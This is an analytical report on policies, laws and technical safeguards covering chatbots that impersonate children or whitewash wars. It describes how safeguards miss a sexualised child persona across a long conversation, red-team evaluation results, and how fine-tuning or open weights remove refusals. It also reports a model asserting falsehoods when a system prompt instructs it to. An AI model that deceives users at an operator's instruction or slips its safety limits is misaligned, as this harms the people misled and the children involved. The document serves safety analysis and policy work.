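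Some newer tools don't use a persona. *ADL’s version of Ai helpful in classrooms* (Acosta, 2026) describes Ora, an assistant for teachers that the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, launched in February 2026. Ora draws on the organisation's own teaching materials instead of the open internet. *Lighthouse* (2026) presents a chatbot that helps people explore civil rights archives. Its developers expect history instructors to reject it as the main interpreter of the documents, but think it could help students find those documents. *Ask Jewish Lives Lets You Talk to Historical Jewish Figures* (Ephross, 2026) reports on a new service that still uses role-play, with characters including Albert Einstein and Emma Goldman.

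A class can also study a child's view of war without a chatbot. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes teaching the Pacific War with one paragraph from the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese girl, who wrote about the Battle of Saipan while working in an aircraft factory. Sand's students ask how she knew what she wrote and what shaped her opinions. Those questions are much harder to answer about a chatbot, because its words come from many sources.

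No published classroom study seems to have tested whether pupils learn more from a historical chatbot than from a diary or a textbook. Pupils' enjoyment would not settle this, since they could enjoy talking to a chatbot that plays a repentant Himmler and come away believing that he repented. In a useful study, researchers would ask pupils some weeks after the lesson who was responsible for Anne Frank's death and whether Himmler ever regretted what he did.

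## What company policies and laws forbid

A company could build an Anne Frank chatbot on Anthropic's model without breaking any rule about personas, but the same chatbot on DeepSeek's service would breach the developer terms, which bar every persona under 18. Laws vary just as much. Some bind the user, while others bind the creator who writes the character, the platform that hosts it or the developer of the model.

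### Company rules on child personas

Anthropic's current policy keeps the 2024 rule, which bars impersonating a minor only as a way of facilitating grooming. The policy therefore still allows simulated pupils, which AIR 2024's entry would cover.

Two other clauses in Anthropic's policy have changed since 2024. The June 2024 version forbade users to "fetishize minors". The current one forbids them to "fetishize or sexualize" minors, including in fiction and role-play with the model, so a user can't defend a sexualised child persona by saying that the child is invented. The 2024 policy also forbade users to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", and the current one has dropped "depict". Read literally, the old rule barred a novel about an abused child and the avatars that describe abuse to trainee interviewers. The new wording could allow both, provided they don't sexualise the child.

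Anthropic's separate rules on deception forbid users from convincing people that they are talking to a human when they aren't, and require consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A companion chatbot that tells a thirteen-year-old it is thirteen too would break these rules if the child believed it, even if the conversation never turned sexual. A chatbot used by police as a decoy would apparently break them as well.

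OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban grooming and "sexualizing children" but have no specific rule on impersonating a minor. They also ban impersonation in general, and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". A convincing bot of Molly Russell would probably break that rule, but one clearly labelled as a simulation might not.

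OpenAI's ban on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" is ambiguous. It appears in a list about teenagers' use of its products, which suggests that it covers role-play by users under 18, but the words also fit role-play about characters under 18. On the second reading, an adult novelist couldn't act out an air raid with a chatbot playing the eleven-year-old evacuee from her novel. The first reading is more likely, because a neighbouring list already bans sexualising children whoever the user is. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the revision as clarifying protections for children and teenagers, which doesn't settle which reading is correct.

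Besides its usage policy, which binds users, OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and guides their training. The Model Spec rules out sexual content involving minors, whatever reason the user gives. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, but these do not cover whether it may speak as a teenager.

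The other companies' rules range from a single phrase to a complete ban.

| Company | Closest rule on child personas | Closest rule on whitewashing war |
|---|---|---|
| Google (policy of December 2024) | No child sexual abuse or exploitation; no impersonating anyone, living or dead, in order to deceive | No incitement to violence |
| Meta | AI Studio characters may not present as under 18; the policy for its downloadable Llama models bans exploiting children but has no persona rule | The Llama policy bans promoting violence or terrorism |
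| xAI (policy of January 2025) | No sexualising or exploiting children | No promoting serious harm to human life |
| DeepSeek | Developers may not present a persona under 18 | The early chat agreement banned beautifying wars of aggression; the English developer terms of March 2026 have no such clause |

Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, which would help a museum or a novelist. Meta is strict about characters on its own apps, which it can remove, and looser about models that other people run.

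All of these companies forbid sexualised child personas, either by name or under a general ban on sexualising or exploiting children. They differ mainly on harmless child personas. For example, a model that plays a ten-year-old stuck on long division breaks DeepSeek's rule. It probably breaks no other company's rule unless it runs on Meta's AI Studio or on JanitorAI, which bans all child personas.

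### Company rules on whitewashing war

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a clause that mentions war propaganda or aggression, but some of their general rules cover parts of what DeepSeek's clause covered.

Anthropic's policy forbids deceptive or misleading information about "events", a word that was not in the 2024 version. This covers denying or minimising a massacre. The policy also bans fake media outlets and feeding search engines or AI systems material that misrepresents its origin, a tactic the Pravda network is suspected of using. A signed essay that argues an invasion was justified and states every fact correctly breaks none of these rules, although someone might say that it promotes violence.

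In 2024 Anthropic barred "violent or gory content that is inspired by real acts of violence", which, read literally, would rule out a detailed description of the Srebrenica massacre. The current policy instead bars promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence. This rule is better for historians because it distinguishes describing a killing from celebrating it. Anthropic has also dropped a ban on advocating any political "issue or position", which could have applied to a student's debate speech.

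The policy also forbids anyone from using Anthropic's models to pick out content for a government to censor, so a ministry couldn't use Claude to find people who break a law against whitewashing acts of war.

OpenAI bans deceit, lobbying and foreign election interference, but none of these bans covers an openly argued defence of a war. Its Model Spec is more relevant because it says the model should be balanced on contested political questions but state plainly that atrocities such as genocide were wrong. This addresses false balance about whether atrocities were wrong, but a model can condemn genocide in general and still present the rulings on Srebrenica as one opinion among several.

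Users who break a usage policy usually lose their account at worst, although OpenAI and Anthropic also report suspected child sexual abuse to outside bodies. Because OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", outsiders also risk losing access if they test whether its models will play a sexualised child.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS), concludes from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments have largely failed to address harms. It recommends legislation, and several American states have already passed some.

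### The Texas law on systems that imitate a child

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids people to "intentionally develop or distribute" an AI system that simulates or describes sexual conduct in text conversations while imitating a child under 18. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025).

The law can apply even when no real child is involved, the user isn't deceived and the conversation isn't obscene. If a man knowingly talks to an invented twelve-year-old, the law binds the people who developed or distributed the system, not the man.

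Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days' notice. A company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies faces no action. Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it considers fixable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers unfixable, with further penalties for each day a violation continues.

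The law is weakest against platforms where users write the characters. A defendant isn't liable if "another person uses" its system in a forbidden way, so the platform can argue that the character's creator is that other person. The creator can argue that a character card is a page of text, not an AI system, so he didn't develop one. A court might reject both arguments, particularly if the platform promoted the character or ignored complaints. Still, the law fits a company that builds its own sexualised child persona much better than it fits the card-sharing site that dominated Graphika's count.

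The law is also too broad in one respect, because it covers conversations that "describe" sexual conduct as well as ones that simulate it. A text chatbot that plays an abused six-year-old for social work students may have to describe such conduct, and the chapter has no exemption for training, research or police work. An attorney general would probably never sue over such a chatbot. The chapter also forbids interpreting it to restrict free speech, so a court could read the ban narrowly.

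### Fictional children in American courts

A company sued by the attorney general could invoke the First Amendment, which protects most fiction from government bans. The North Dakota Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026), a memorandum for lawmakers, describes two relevant exceptions that the Supreme Court has made to this protection.

One is for obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test:

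1. The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest (a shameful or unhealthy interest in sex).
2. It depicts or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The other exception is for sexual images of real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court let states ban these images without proving they are obscene, because making and selling them harms the child. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish people for possessing them privately.

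Congress then tried to treat invented children the same way, with a 1996 law that banned images of what "appears to be" a child. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The majority reasoned that an image of an invented child records no crime and creates no victim. The government argued that such images might encourage abuse, but the Court held that a tendency to encourage illegal acts isn't enough to justify banning speech. The majority also mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*, whose lovers are well under 18, as the kind of subject the ban could threaten.

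Much of the debate over escalation therefore matters less in American courts than in ethics. Even good evidence that sexualised child personas make some users more dangerous might not justify banning conversations that aren't obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, which covers computer images that viewers can't distinguish from a real minor and obscene images of invented minors. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld its provision on offering and soliciting such material.

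Federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so the definition doesn't cover a chatbot that produces only text. Obscenity law can still apply, because the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Dwight Whorley, partly for emails that described the sexual abuse of children. His case is the closest precedent for a chatbot because those emails were text and the children were invented.

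The user is harder to prosecute than the operator. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Osborne* removed that protection only for images of real children. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children against a man who still faced charges of producing and distributing them. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal. A user who only keeps his chats with a fictional child has at least as strong an argument under *Stanley*.

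*Miller* requires a jury to judge the work "as a whole", but a chatbot writes something different for each user, so it isn't obvious whether the work is one reply, one conversation or the persona. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected. JCOTS notes that users could also claim a right to receive the output, since the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers.

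Because the Texas law does not require obscenity, it is more exposed to such a challenge than a law that does.

### A federal bill on "minor-simulating chatbots"

Four U.S. senators, two from each party, have tried to avoid that problem with the *Stopping Illegal Minor Simulations Act* (2026), a Senate bill. It would forbid owners and operators to offer a chatbot designed to simulate a minor in sexually explicit conduct or conversation, but only where this is obscene and would also break a criminal law that applies in the place concerned. The ban would apply even if the minor does not exist. Anyone who broke the law wilfully would face a criminal fine of up to $100,000, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of the same size for each violation.

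The bill is more careful than the Texas law about legitimate uses. It lets police forces that investigate the sexual exploitation of children apply for an exemption, which would cover some decoys. Its prohibitions explicitly exclude testing a chatbot for violations and publishing the results. That would remove one legal risk for researchers, but companies could still close their accounts. The bill also creates no liability for users who aren't operators.

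The bill's wording leaves two gaps. First, it requires that the conversation break some other criminal law, which is confusing because talking to a machine is rarely the crime that the conversation depicts. A court would have to decide whether the talk itself must be illegal or whether it is enough that it would be illegal with a real child. Second, the bill uses the word "designed", and a general model that plays a child because a user asked it to is probably not designed for that, so the bill is aimed at ready-made personas.

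The sponsors don't agree on whom the bill protects. In *Husted introduces bill to protect kids from sexually explicit AI chatbots* (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2026), Bill Cassidy says that the bots "corrupt the user" and make the abuse of real children more likely. Chris Coons says the bill will stop explicit conversations between children and chatbots. The bill's text doesn't mention child users, so it would protect them only from sexually explicit bots that pose as children.

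The U.S. Senate record shows that the bill was introduced on 3 June 2026 and went to the Judiciary Committee. JCOTS reported in August that Congress had passed no chatbot law.

### State laws that protect child users

Most American chatbot laws base their rules on the user's age. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. According to JCOTS, governors had signed 16 by the end of July, and most of those address emotional dependence, self-harm and similar risks to users.

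California's *SB 243*, which several other states have copied, is typical. An operator that knows a user is a minor must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Those duties don't apply when an adult talks to a sexualised child persona.

Some of these laws apply to chatbots that pose as a child's friend. From July 2027, Georgia will require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent statements that would lead a reasonable minor to believe the chatbot is human, according to the North Dakota memorandum. Laws that take effect in Connecticut and Washington in January 2027 restrict chatbots from encouraging a child to hide things from parents or other adults. Under such a rule, a bot that told a ten-year-old "Secret's safe with me" could cause legal trouble for its operator, whatever age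 the bot claimed to be. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* reports a similar measure that stops chatbots from presenting themselves as real or fictional humans in ways that could mislead minors.

Older criminal laws can apply to an adult who uses a child persona. In North Dakota, an adult who portrays himself as a minor and induces a real minor to take part in a sexual performance commits one of the state's most serious felonies, whether he wrote the messages himself or had a model write them. The memorandum that describes this law also counts 46 states that have criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material. North Dakota's ban on such material covers visual representations, however, and a law of that kind would not apply to a text-only bot.

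### Britain and the European Union

British law is also strictest about pictures. It bans possessing realistic computer-made images of child abuse and, since 2010, some drawings of it. A text conversation falls under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which applies to people who publish obscene material but not to those who only read it. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene text to one other person in an online chat can count as publication. Prosecutors could try the same argument against a chatbot's operator, though a case where a machine composed the text would be new.

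The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove such content. In November 2024, after bots imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey were discovered, the regulator Ofcom told companies that the Act covers chatbots that users make and share with other users. This includes most character platforms. The Act less clearly covers chatbots that companies build themselves and that don't share content between users. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

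In the European Union, a new ban in the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and it binds both the companies that supply these systems and those that use them. The ban probably doesn't cover a bot that only writes text, because the EU's 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children defines the illegal material as something that "visually depicts" a child or a realistic image of one. The ban would much more clearly cover a companion site that sold pictures along with its sexualised child personas, like the one the Internet Watch Foundation described. The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and this rule covers a bot posing as a teenage peer.

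### Treaties and laws on praising war

Laws on war propaganda have a longer history than laws on chatbots, and almost all of them were written for human speakers.

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 20 | Propaganda for war | States, which must ban it in their own law |
| EU framework decision of 2008 | Publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes in a way likely to incite violence or hatred against a group | Member states, whose laws then bind speakers |
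| German Criminal Code, section 140 | Publicly approving of certain crimes, including aggression, in a way likely to disturb the peace | Speakers and publishers |
| Ukrainian Criminal Code, Article 436-2 | Justifying, denying or recognising as lawful Russia's aggression since 2014; glorifying those who take part | Speakers and distributors, with heavier penalties for using the media |
| Russian Criminal Code, Articles 207.3 and 280.3 | Spreading "knowingly false" information about the army; discrediting it | Speakers and publishers |
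| Chinese laws on heroes and martyrs and on public order | Beautifying wars or acts of aggression; denying the deeds of heroes | Speakers, publishers and online platforms |

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights states that "any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law." In 1983, the UN committee that monitors the covenant said this covers propaganda that threatens or results in aggression, and that states may still argue for their right of self-defence. The ban therefore does not cover a student essay that whitewashes the 1939 invasion of Poland. The United States ratified the covenant on condition that Article 20 could not restrict speech its constitution protects, and Britain and several Nordic countries also entered reservations. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

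Article 20 still has some legal force. In July 2022 the EU's General Court cited it in upholding the ban on broadcasting RT's French channel. The court reasoned that propaganda for war includes sustained support for an ongoing illegal war, especially from a broadcaster the aggressor controls. The ban applies to companies that carry RT's content but not to viewers who repeat its arguments.

The EU's framework decision concentrates on atrocities. It doesn't list aggression as a separate crime, although one clause refers to the crimes in the Nuremberg tribunal's charter, which include waging aggressive war. States may limit the offences of denial and trivialisation to crimes established by a final court ruling, which would include Srebrenica but not a massacre that no court has examined. This option partly answers the censorship objection.

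Germany's rule on approval does cover aggression, but two cases from 2023 show that the outcome depends heavily on the exact words. A Cologne court fined a pro-Russian activist 900 euros for saying that Russia was not the aggressor and was helping to end the war. A Berlin court acquitted a peace activist who had called at a Soviet war memorial for an honest attempt to understand Russia's reasons. The judgments roughly follow the difference between justifying a war and explaining it. But both people had to defend their remarks in a criminal court, and that prospect may deter others from lawful speech.

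### Laws that protect victims and laws that protect governments

Telling a hostile crowd in Berlin that Russian troops killed nobody in Bucha could break a 2022 German law on denying war crimes, which protects the memory of the victims. Russia also punishes false statements about a war, but its law protects the army that investigators hold responsible for the killings in Bucha. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for spreading false information about the army after he described those killings on YouTube.

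German and Russian law differ partly in who decides what is true. A German court must examine the evidence that the crime took place, and the accused can challenge it. Russian courts have relied on the defence ministry's statements, which makes the accused's evidence almost irrelevant. Germany's rules also apply to crimes by any state, including Germany, whereas Russia's protect only its own forces and state bodies, and those who help them. Russia has an older law against publicly calling for a war of aggression, but has not used it against supporters of the invasion of Ukraine.

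Ukraine's law falls between these two. It concerns an invasion that the UN General Assembly condemned, and it punishes people who excuse violence against their own neighbours. But it names one aggressor and forbids presenting the war as an internal civil conflict. Historians can reasonably discuss how far local people took part in the fighting in Donbas in 2014, and a suspicious prosecutor could see a careful account of that as an offence. The basic offence carries up to three years in prison, and the most serious up to eight. Many democracies restrict speech while under attack, so the harder test will be whether Ukraine keeps the law after the war.

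A clause in China's revised public-order law, in force since January 2026, lets police detain people for up to 15 days for spreading material that glorifies aggression. The same clause also covers denying heroes' deeds, and the 2018 law on heroes and martyrs likewise combines the two. In 2021 a court used the rules on heroes to jail the blogger Qiu Ziming for eight months for questioning the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India, although nobody in the case had praised a war of aggression.

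These laws fit chatbots badly because most of the European offences require a public statement. If a chatbot tells one user in private that an invasion was justified, that is usually not an offence. If the user then posts the reply, the user becomes the one making the statement. French prosecutors could look into Grok's replies on X because those replies were public.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat the company that provides a chatbot as the producer of what it writes. If the output is illegal, the provider must stop it and correct the model, for instance by further training. DeepSeek and Baidu therefore have a legal reason to prevent their chatbots from beautifying aggression, even in a private conversation, whereas an American developer has only its own policy.

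## How safeguards are built and where they fail

Companies enforce their usage policies through a combination of training, filters and checks, because each works with different information.

Suppose a user of a character platform creates a bot called Lily. The public description says she is shy, good at drawing and new in town. Her full definition, which only the creator and the platform can read, says she is in the seventh grade, or about twelve. An adult stranger finds her in the catalogue and talks to her about drawing. An hour later he turns the conversation romantic, which the platform's rules forbid.

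### Before the first message

The platform can first stop this when the creator publishes Lily. Software or a moderator can search her definition for signs that she is a child, but checking only her public description would reveal nothing wrong. Outsiders can usually see only that description, because most platforms keep full definitions private, as Wei, Zhang and Tyson point out in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*.

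Even with the full definition, a reviewer can't tell what the bot is for. A children's author could have written the same text to try out dialogue, and the review happens before anyone has talked to the bot. A platform can avoid guessing at intentions by banning every child persona, as JanitorAI does, but it still has to work out which characters are children.

Platforms may check a user's age by asking for a date of birth, an identity document or a selfie from which software estimates it. A good check keeps children away from adult bots, but it doesn't stop the adult user in this case from talking to Lily, because it checks his age and not the persona's. Meta's block on teenagers' accounts has the same limit.

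### While the chatbot is replying

Once the conversation starts, the model's own training is the main safeguard. Developers collect risky requests, pair them with the replies they want and adjust the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. In later rounds they reward replies that human graders or other models rate highly. The finished model generalises from these examples rather than checking requests against a list of forbidden ones, so it handles familiar kinds of request more reliably than unusual ones.

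The model receives more information about Lily than most of the other safeguards do, because it gets her full definition along with the conversation. But developers have also trained it to follow instructions and stay in character, and the platform may have trained it further. Wei and colleagues write that many character platforms fine-tune existing models (train them further on chosen examples) to keep personas consistent and allow less restricted talk. They cite research in which fine-tuning for one purpose weakened a model's safety training in unrelated areas.

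The system prompt can restate the rules, such as an instruction to drop any romantic scene if a character might be under 18. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer. But on a character platform, the system prompt normally contains the persona as well. The model is then instructed both to play the persona and to stop under certain conditions, and it has to detect when those conditions apply.

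A separate input classifier reads what the user writes, and an output classifier reads the reply before or shortly after the user gets it. Each produces a score, and the company blocks anything above a threshold. Setting the threshold is difficult because forbidden conversations are rare. Suppose a platform has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve a sexualised child persona. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 950 forbidden conversations and about 100,000 permitted ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A higher threshold would block many fewer permitted conversations but let more forbidden ones through.

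Adding a second safeguard helps most when it fails on different conversations from the first. If the model misses a fraction m₁ of the forbidden conversations and the classifier misses m₂, and the two fail independently, the fraction that gets past both is

m = m₁ · m₂.

If the classifier and the model each missed 10 percent of cases independently, only 1 percent would get through both. But their misses are unlikely to be independent in Lily's case. If nothing in the conversation makes her age clear, the model may overlook it for the same reason the classifier does, and the share that gets through could be much closer to 10 percent.

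### After the conversation

A company can also look for patterns across an account that no single message reveals, such as a creator who publishes many similar characters or a user who keeps steering different bots the same way. This is harder when the platform rents its model from a developer, because the developer can monitor the text that passes through its systems, but the platform holds the users' accounts.

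Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* leaves much of the work of protecting children to the businesses that build on Anthropic's models. These businesses must follow the ban on sexualising minors whatever the size of their platform, and they are responsible for safeguards against their own users breaking it. Anthropic monitors use of its models and acts on violations. It recommends several outside services but doesn't require businesses to use any of them.

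Many of those services were made for pictures. Hash-matching, for example, computes a fingerprint of each uploaded file and compares it with those of known abuse images. It is very good at finding copies of those images but cannot detect a text-based persona such as Lily. Thorn, an American child-protection group, also offers software that looks for signs of grooming. This software is more relevant, but a classifier trained on adults who approach real children may not recognise an adult talking to a chatbot.

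Reports to child-protection bodies are the last layer of safeguards. Platforms in the United States that know of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A conversation with Lily probably doesn't trigger that duty, since it contains no images. Anthropic says it also reports other forms of child exploitation. Reporting matters most when a user mentions a real child he knows, because the police, unlike a filter, can then protect that child.

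### Why child personas are hard to catch

Safeguards miss the Lily persona because the evidence is spread across the conversation. Her age appears in the character definition, or in a remark about homework near the start, and the romantic messages come an hour later. Neither part breaks a rule about sexual content on its own. A classifier that reads one message at a time, or only the last few, misses the connection. Reading the whole conversation at every turn would help, but it takes more computation and doesn't solve the problem of ages that are implied rather than stated.

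Stricter filters also flag the wrong people. When an adult tells a chatbot about sexual abuse she suffered at twelve, her messages mention a child's age close to a sexual act. Her conversation can look worse than Lily's if it is judged word by word.

Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much harder long conversations are for a model than single requests. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes two tests of Claude Fable 5.1. In the first, Anthropic sent the model single requests in seven languages. In the second, it held longer conversations in which another Claude model played a user, with a persona, a goal and tactics that policy experts had written. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran both tests twice, once without a system prompt and once with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site.

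| Child-safety test | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to single harmful requests, no system prompt | 100% | 100% | 99.90% |
| Long conversations passed, no system prompt | 88% (±5) | 86% (±4) | 84% (±6) |
| Long conversations passed, claude.ai prompt | 98% (±2) | 99% (±2) | 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, claude.ai prompt | 0.45% | 0.19% | 0.17% |

All three models almost never failed on a single request, but without a system prompt they failed in more than a tenth of the long conversations. The claude.ai prompt, which is a page or so of instructions, removed nearly all of those failures and caused very few needless refusals. Other companies that build on the models get this benefit only if they write similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages them to do.

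When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged room for improvement on child safety. It said that changes to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with the problems and that it was working on them in training. The September figures do not yet show an improvement from training. They fell from 88 to 84 percent, a drop within the margin of error. The tests left out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, so ordinary users should encounter fewer failures.

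These scores are weak evidence of how the model handles child personas. In the failures Anthropic describes, the model accepted an academic or protective reason for the request and gave too much detail on subjects such as grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that protective literature contains the same detail. It also tested requests for help building systems that produce or distribute abuse material, but it mentions no test of whether the model would speak as a child in a romantic or sexual conversation. Anthropic doesn't publish its scenarios, so some of the simulated users may have asked for this.

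OpenAI's published tests on minors are mostly about the user's age. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) each have a separate evaluation for users under 18. In its summary of the Astra results, OpenAI reports that the model applies limits suited to young users more consistently. That is useful, but a model could set sensible limits for a fourteen-year-old user and still agree to play a child that age for an adult.

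Google has given less detail. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it stated that the model had met the company's own child-safety thresholds for launch, but it didn't disclose the thresholds or the model's scores. Outsiders can't tell from that whether the tests included child personas.

### Sixteen character platforms

Developers test their models in roughly the form they release, whereas Wei and colleagues tested the characters that people talk to on character platforms. On each of 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, they selected the 100 most popular characters and another 100 at random. They drew 5,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark whose 16 categories include adult content, illegal activities and false beliefs. They asked each character 50 of these questions, each in a new chat, which covered the full set twice per platform.

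A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe. Some characters are meant to produce adult content, so the researchers didn't count it against them.

On average, 65.1 percent of the platforms' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7 percent for ten ordinary models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The best platform gave unsafe answers to almost 39 percent of the questions and the worst to about 80 percent, while every ordinary model stayed below 25 percent. For false beliefs, the rate of unsafe answers was close to zero for the ordinary models and around 60 percent for the typical platform. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content did so, or gave some other unsafe answer, on 46 percent of the adult-content questions.

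Seven of the ten ordinary models were open-weight, so the difference between closed and open models doesn't fully explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from what the platforms do afterwards, such as fine-tuning or adding persona instructions. The researchers couldn't inspect the platforms to find out which.

The researchers asked each question twice in a row and judged the two replies together, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user says. This may have raised the failure rates by giving each character two chances to fail. The researchers also held no long conversations, which may have lowered the rates, since Anthropic's results suggest that failures are more common in them.

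To see which characters failed most, Wei and colleagues subtracted the platform's unsafe rate from the character's:

normalised score = character's unsafe rate − platform's unsafe rate.

Villains, criminals and sex workers had rates of unsafe answers more than 15 points above their platform's average, and cruel, vain or corrupt characters were about 13 points above. Humble and optimistic characters were about 10 points below. Villains and similar characters also gave more unsafe answers on practical matters such as crime, which is more surprising than their talking like villains. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. A platform that tightened its safeguards might therefore annoy the users of its most popular bots.

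Child characters were among the safer groups, at 9.7 points below average, but this may partly reflect the choice of questions. Testers asked for things like criminal advice and false claims, which a character written as a child may provide badly or not at all. Nobody tried to start a romantic conversation with the child characters. Wei and colleagues also note that such characters have to be kept free of adult content. Many creators ignore this rule, judging by the 10,000 sexualised child personas that Graphika counted.

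The researchers then trained a program to predict which characters were unsafe from features such as personality, occupation and relationship to the user. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe characters it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. They excluded borderline characters, those between the average and one standard deviation above it, so the program sorted only the clearer cases. The best score for adult content alone was 0.59.

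Wei and colleagues sensibly suggest using such predictions for warnings, search filters and advice to creators. But if a platform also used the overall score to decide which bots its moderators check first, it would probably put child characters near the bottom of the queue, and Lily, who is shy and likes drawing, even lower.

### Why whitewashing is hard to catch

A safeguard can look for Lily's age, but whitewashing has no equivalent fact to look for. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The army first told the public that its troops had killed 128 enemy fighters. A sentence repeating that claim contains no slur, threat or praise of violence. A classifier can recognise it as whitewashing only if it has learned what happened at My Lai, and even then it may wrongly flag a historian who quotes the sentence to expose it.

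The safeguards around Lily do little against a sentence that whitewashes an act of war. Age checks are irrelevant. Reviewing bot descriptions would catch a character advertised as a war criminal's admirer, but most requests for whitewashing go to a general chatbot with no description. Account monitoring can find someone who requests the same article in twelve languages, but not someone who requests it in only one. Companies have no list of known false captions to match against and no national centre to report them to.

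Word filters can make whitewashing worse by blocking honest accounts of a massacre, which use more violent words than dishonest ones. The filter that apparently removed Alice's correct answer about Bucha had a similar effect.

A company could instead give a judge model a short list of established facts about an event and ask whether a chatbot's reply contradicts or omits them. This would probably work well for Srebrenica, where courts have settled the main facts. But checking every reply would be slow and expensive, and someone would have to write a list for each war. The method also wouldn't work for very recent killings, because there would be no reliable facts to list yet.

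So safeguards depend mostly on training, and some of Anthropic's recent results are discouraging. Its reviewers found the unrestricted form of the September model, Mythos 5.1, slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. The company also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt that tells it to assert something it would otherwise identify as false, if it rates the harm as low. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of those false claims concerned a war, and the model might or might not rate a museum operator's instruction to call an invasion a liberation as low-harm.

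The closest Anthropic's report comes to testing for war propaganda is a set of 160 conversations about influence operations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. One scenario involves adapting a government's narratives for new audiences, and partial help counts as a failure. In one case the model helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but refused to write the posting schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent. This is a reasonable place to draw the line for deception, but it wouldn't stop someone from publishing a whitewashed history under their own name.

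### Models without the outer layers

When someone downloads an open-weight model, training is the only one of these safeguards that comes with it. The user can leave out classifiers, write any system prompt and train the refusals away. If the developer later finds a weakness, it can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

*The Safety Divide*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), offers some evidence on atrocity denial. It tested 17 open-weight models on ten prompts, ten times each, and compared the results with those of GPT-4o and GPT-5. When a prompt asked for a persuasive case that the Holocaust didn't happen, ADL classed 14 percent of the replies as harmful, or about 24 of 170. The figure was 68 percent for a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, so the models seem to have learned more caution about Holocaust denial than about some kinds of weapon. Holocaust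 denial is an easy case, though, because developers have known about it for years.

ADL combined three rates into a guardrail score:

G = w_R · R + w_E · (1 − E) + (1 − w_R − w_E) · (1 − H).

R is the share of replies that refused, E is the share that got around the rules with a phrase such as "for educational purposes only", and H is the share with harmful content. The weights w_R and w_E depended on the prompt. Of the models ADL ranked, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57.

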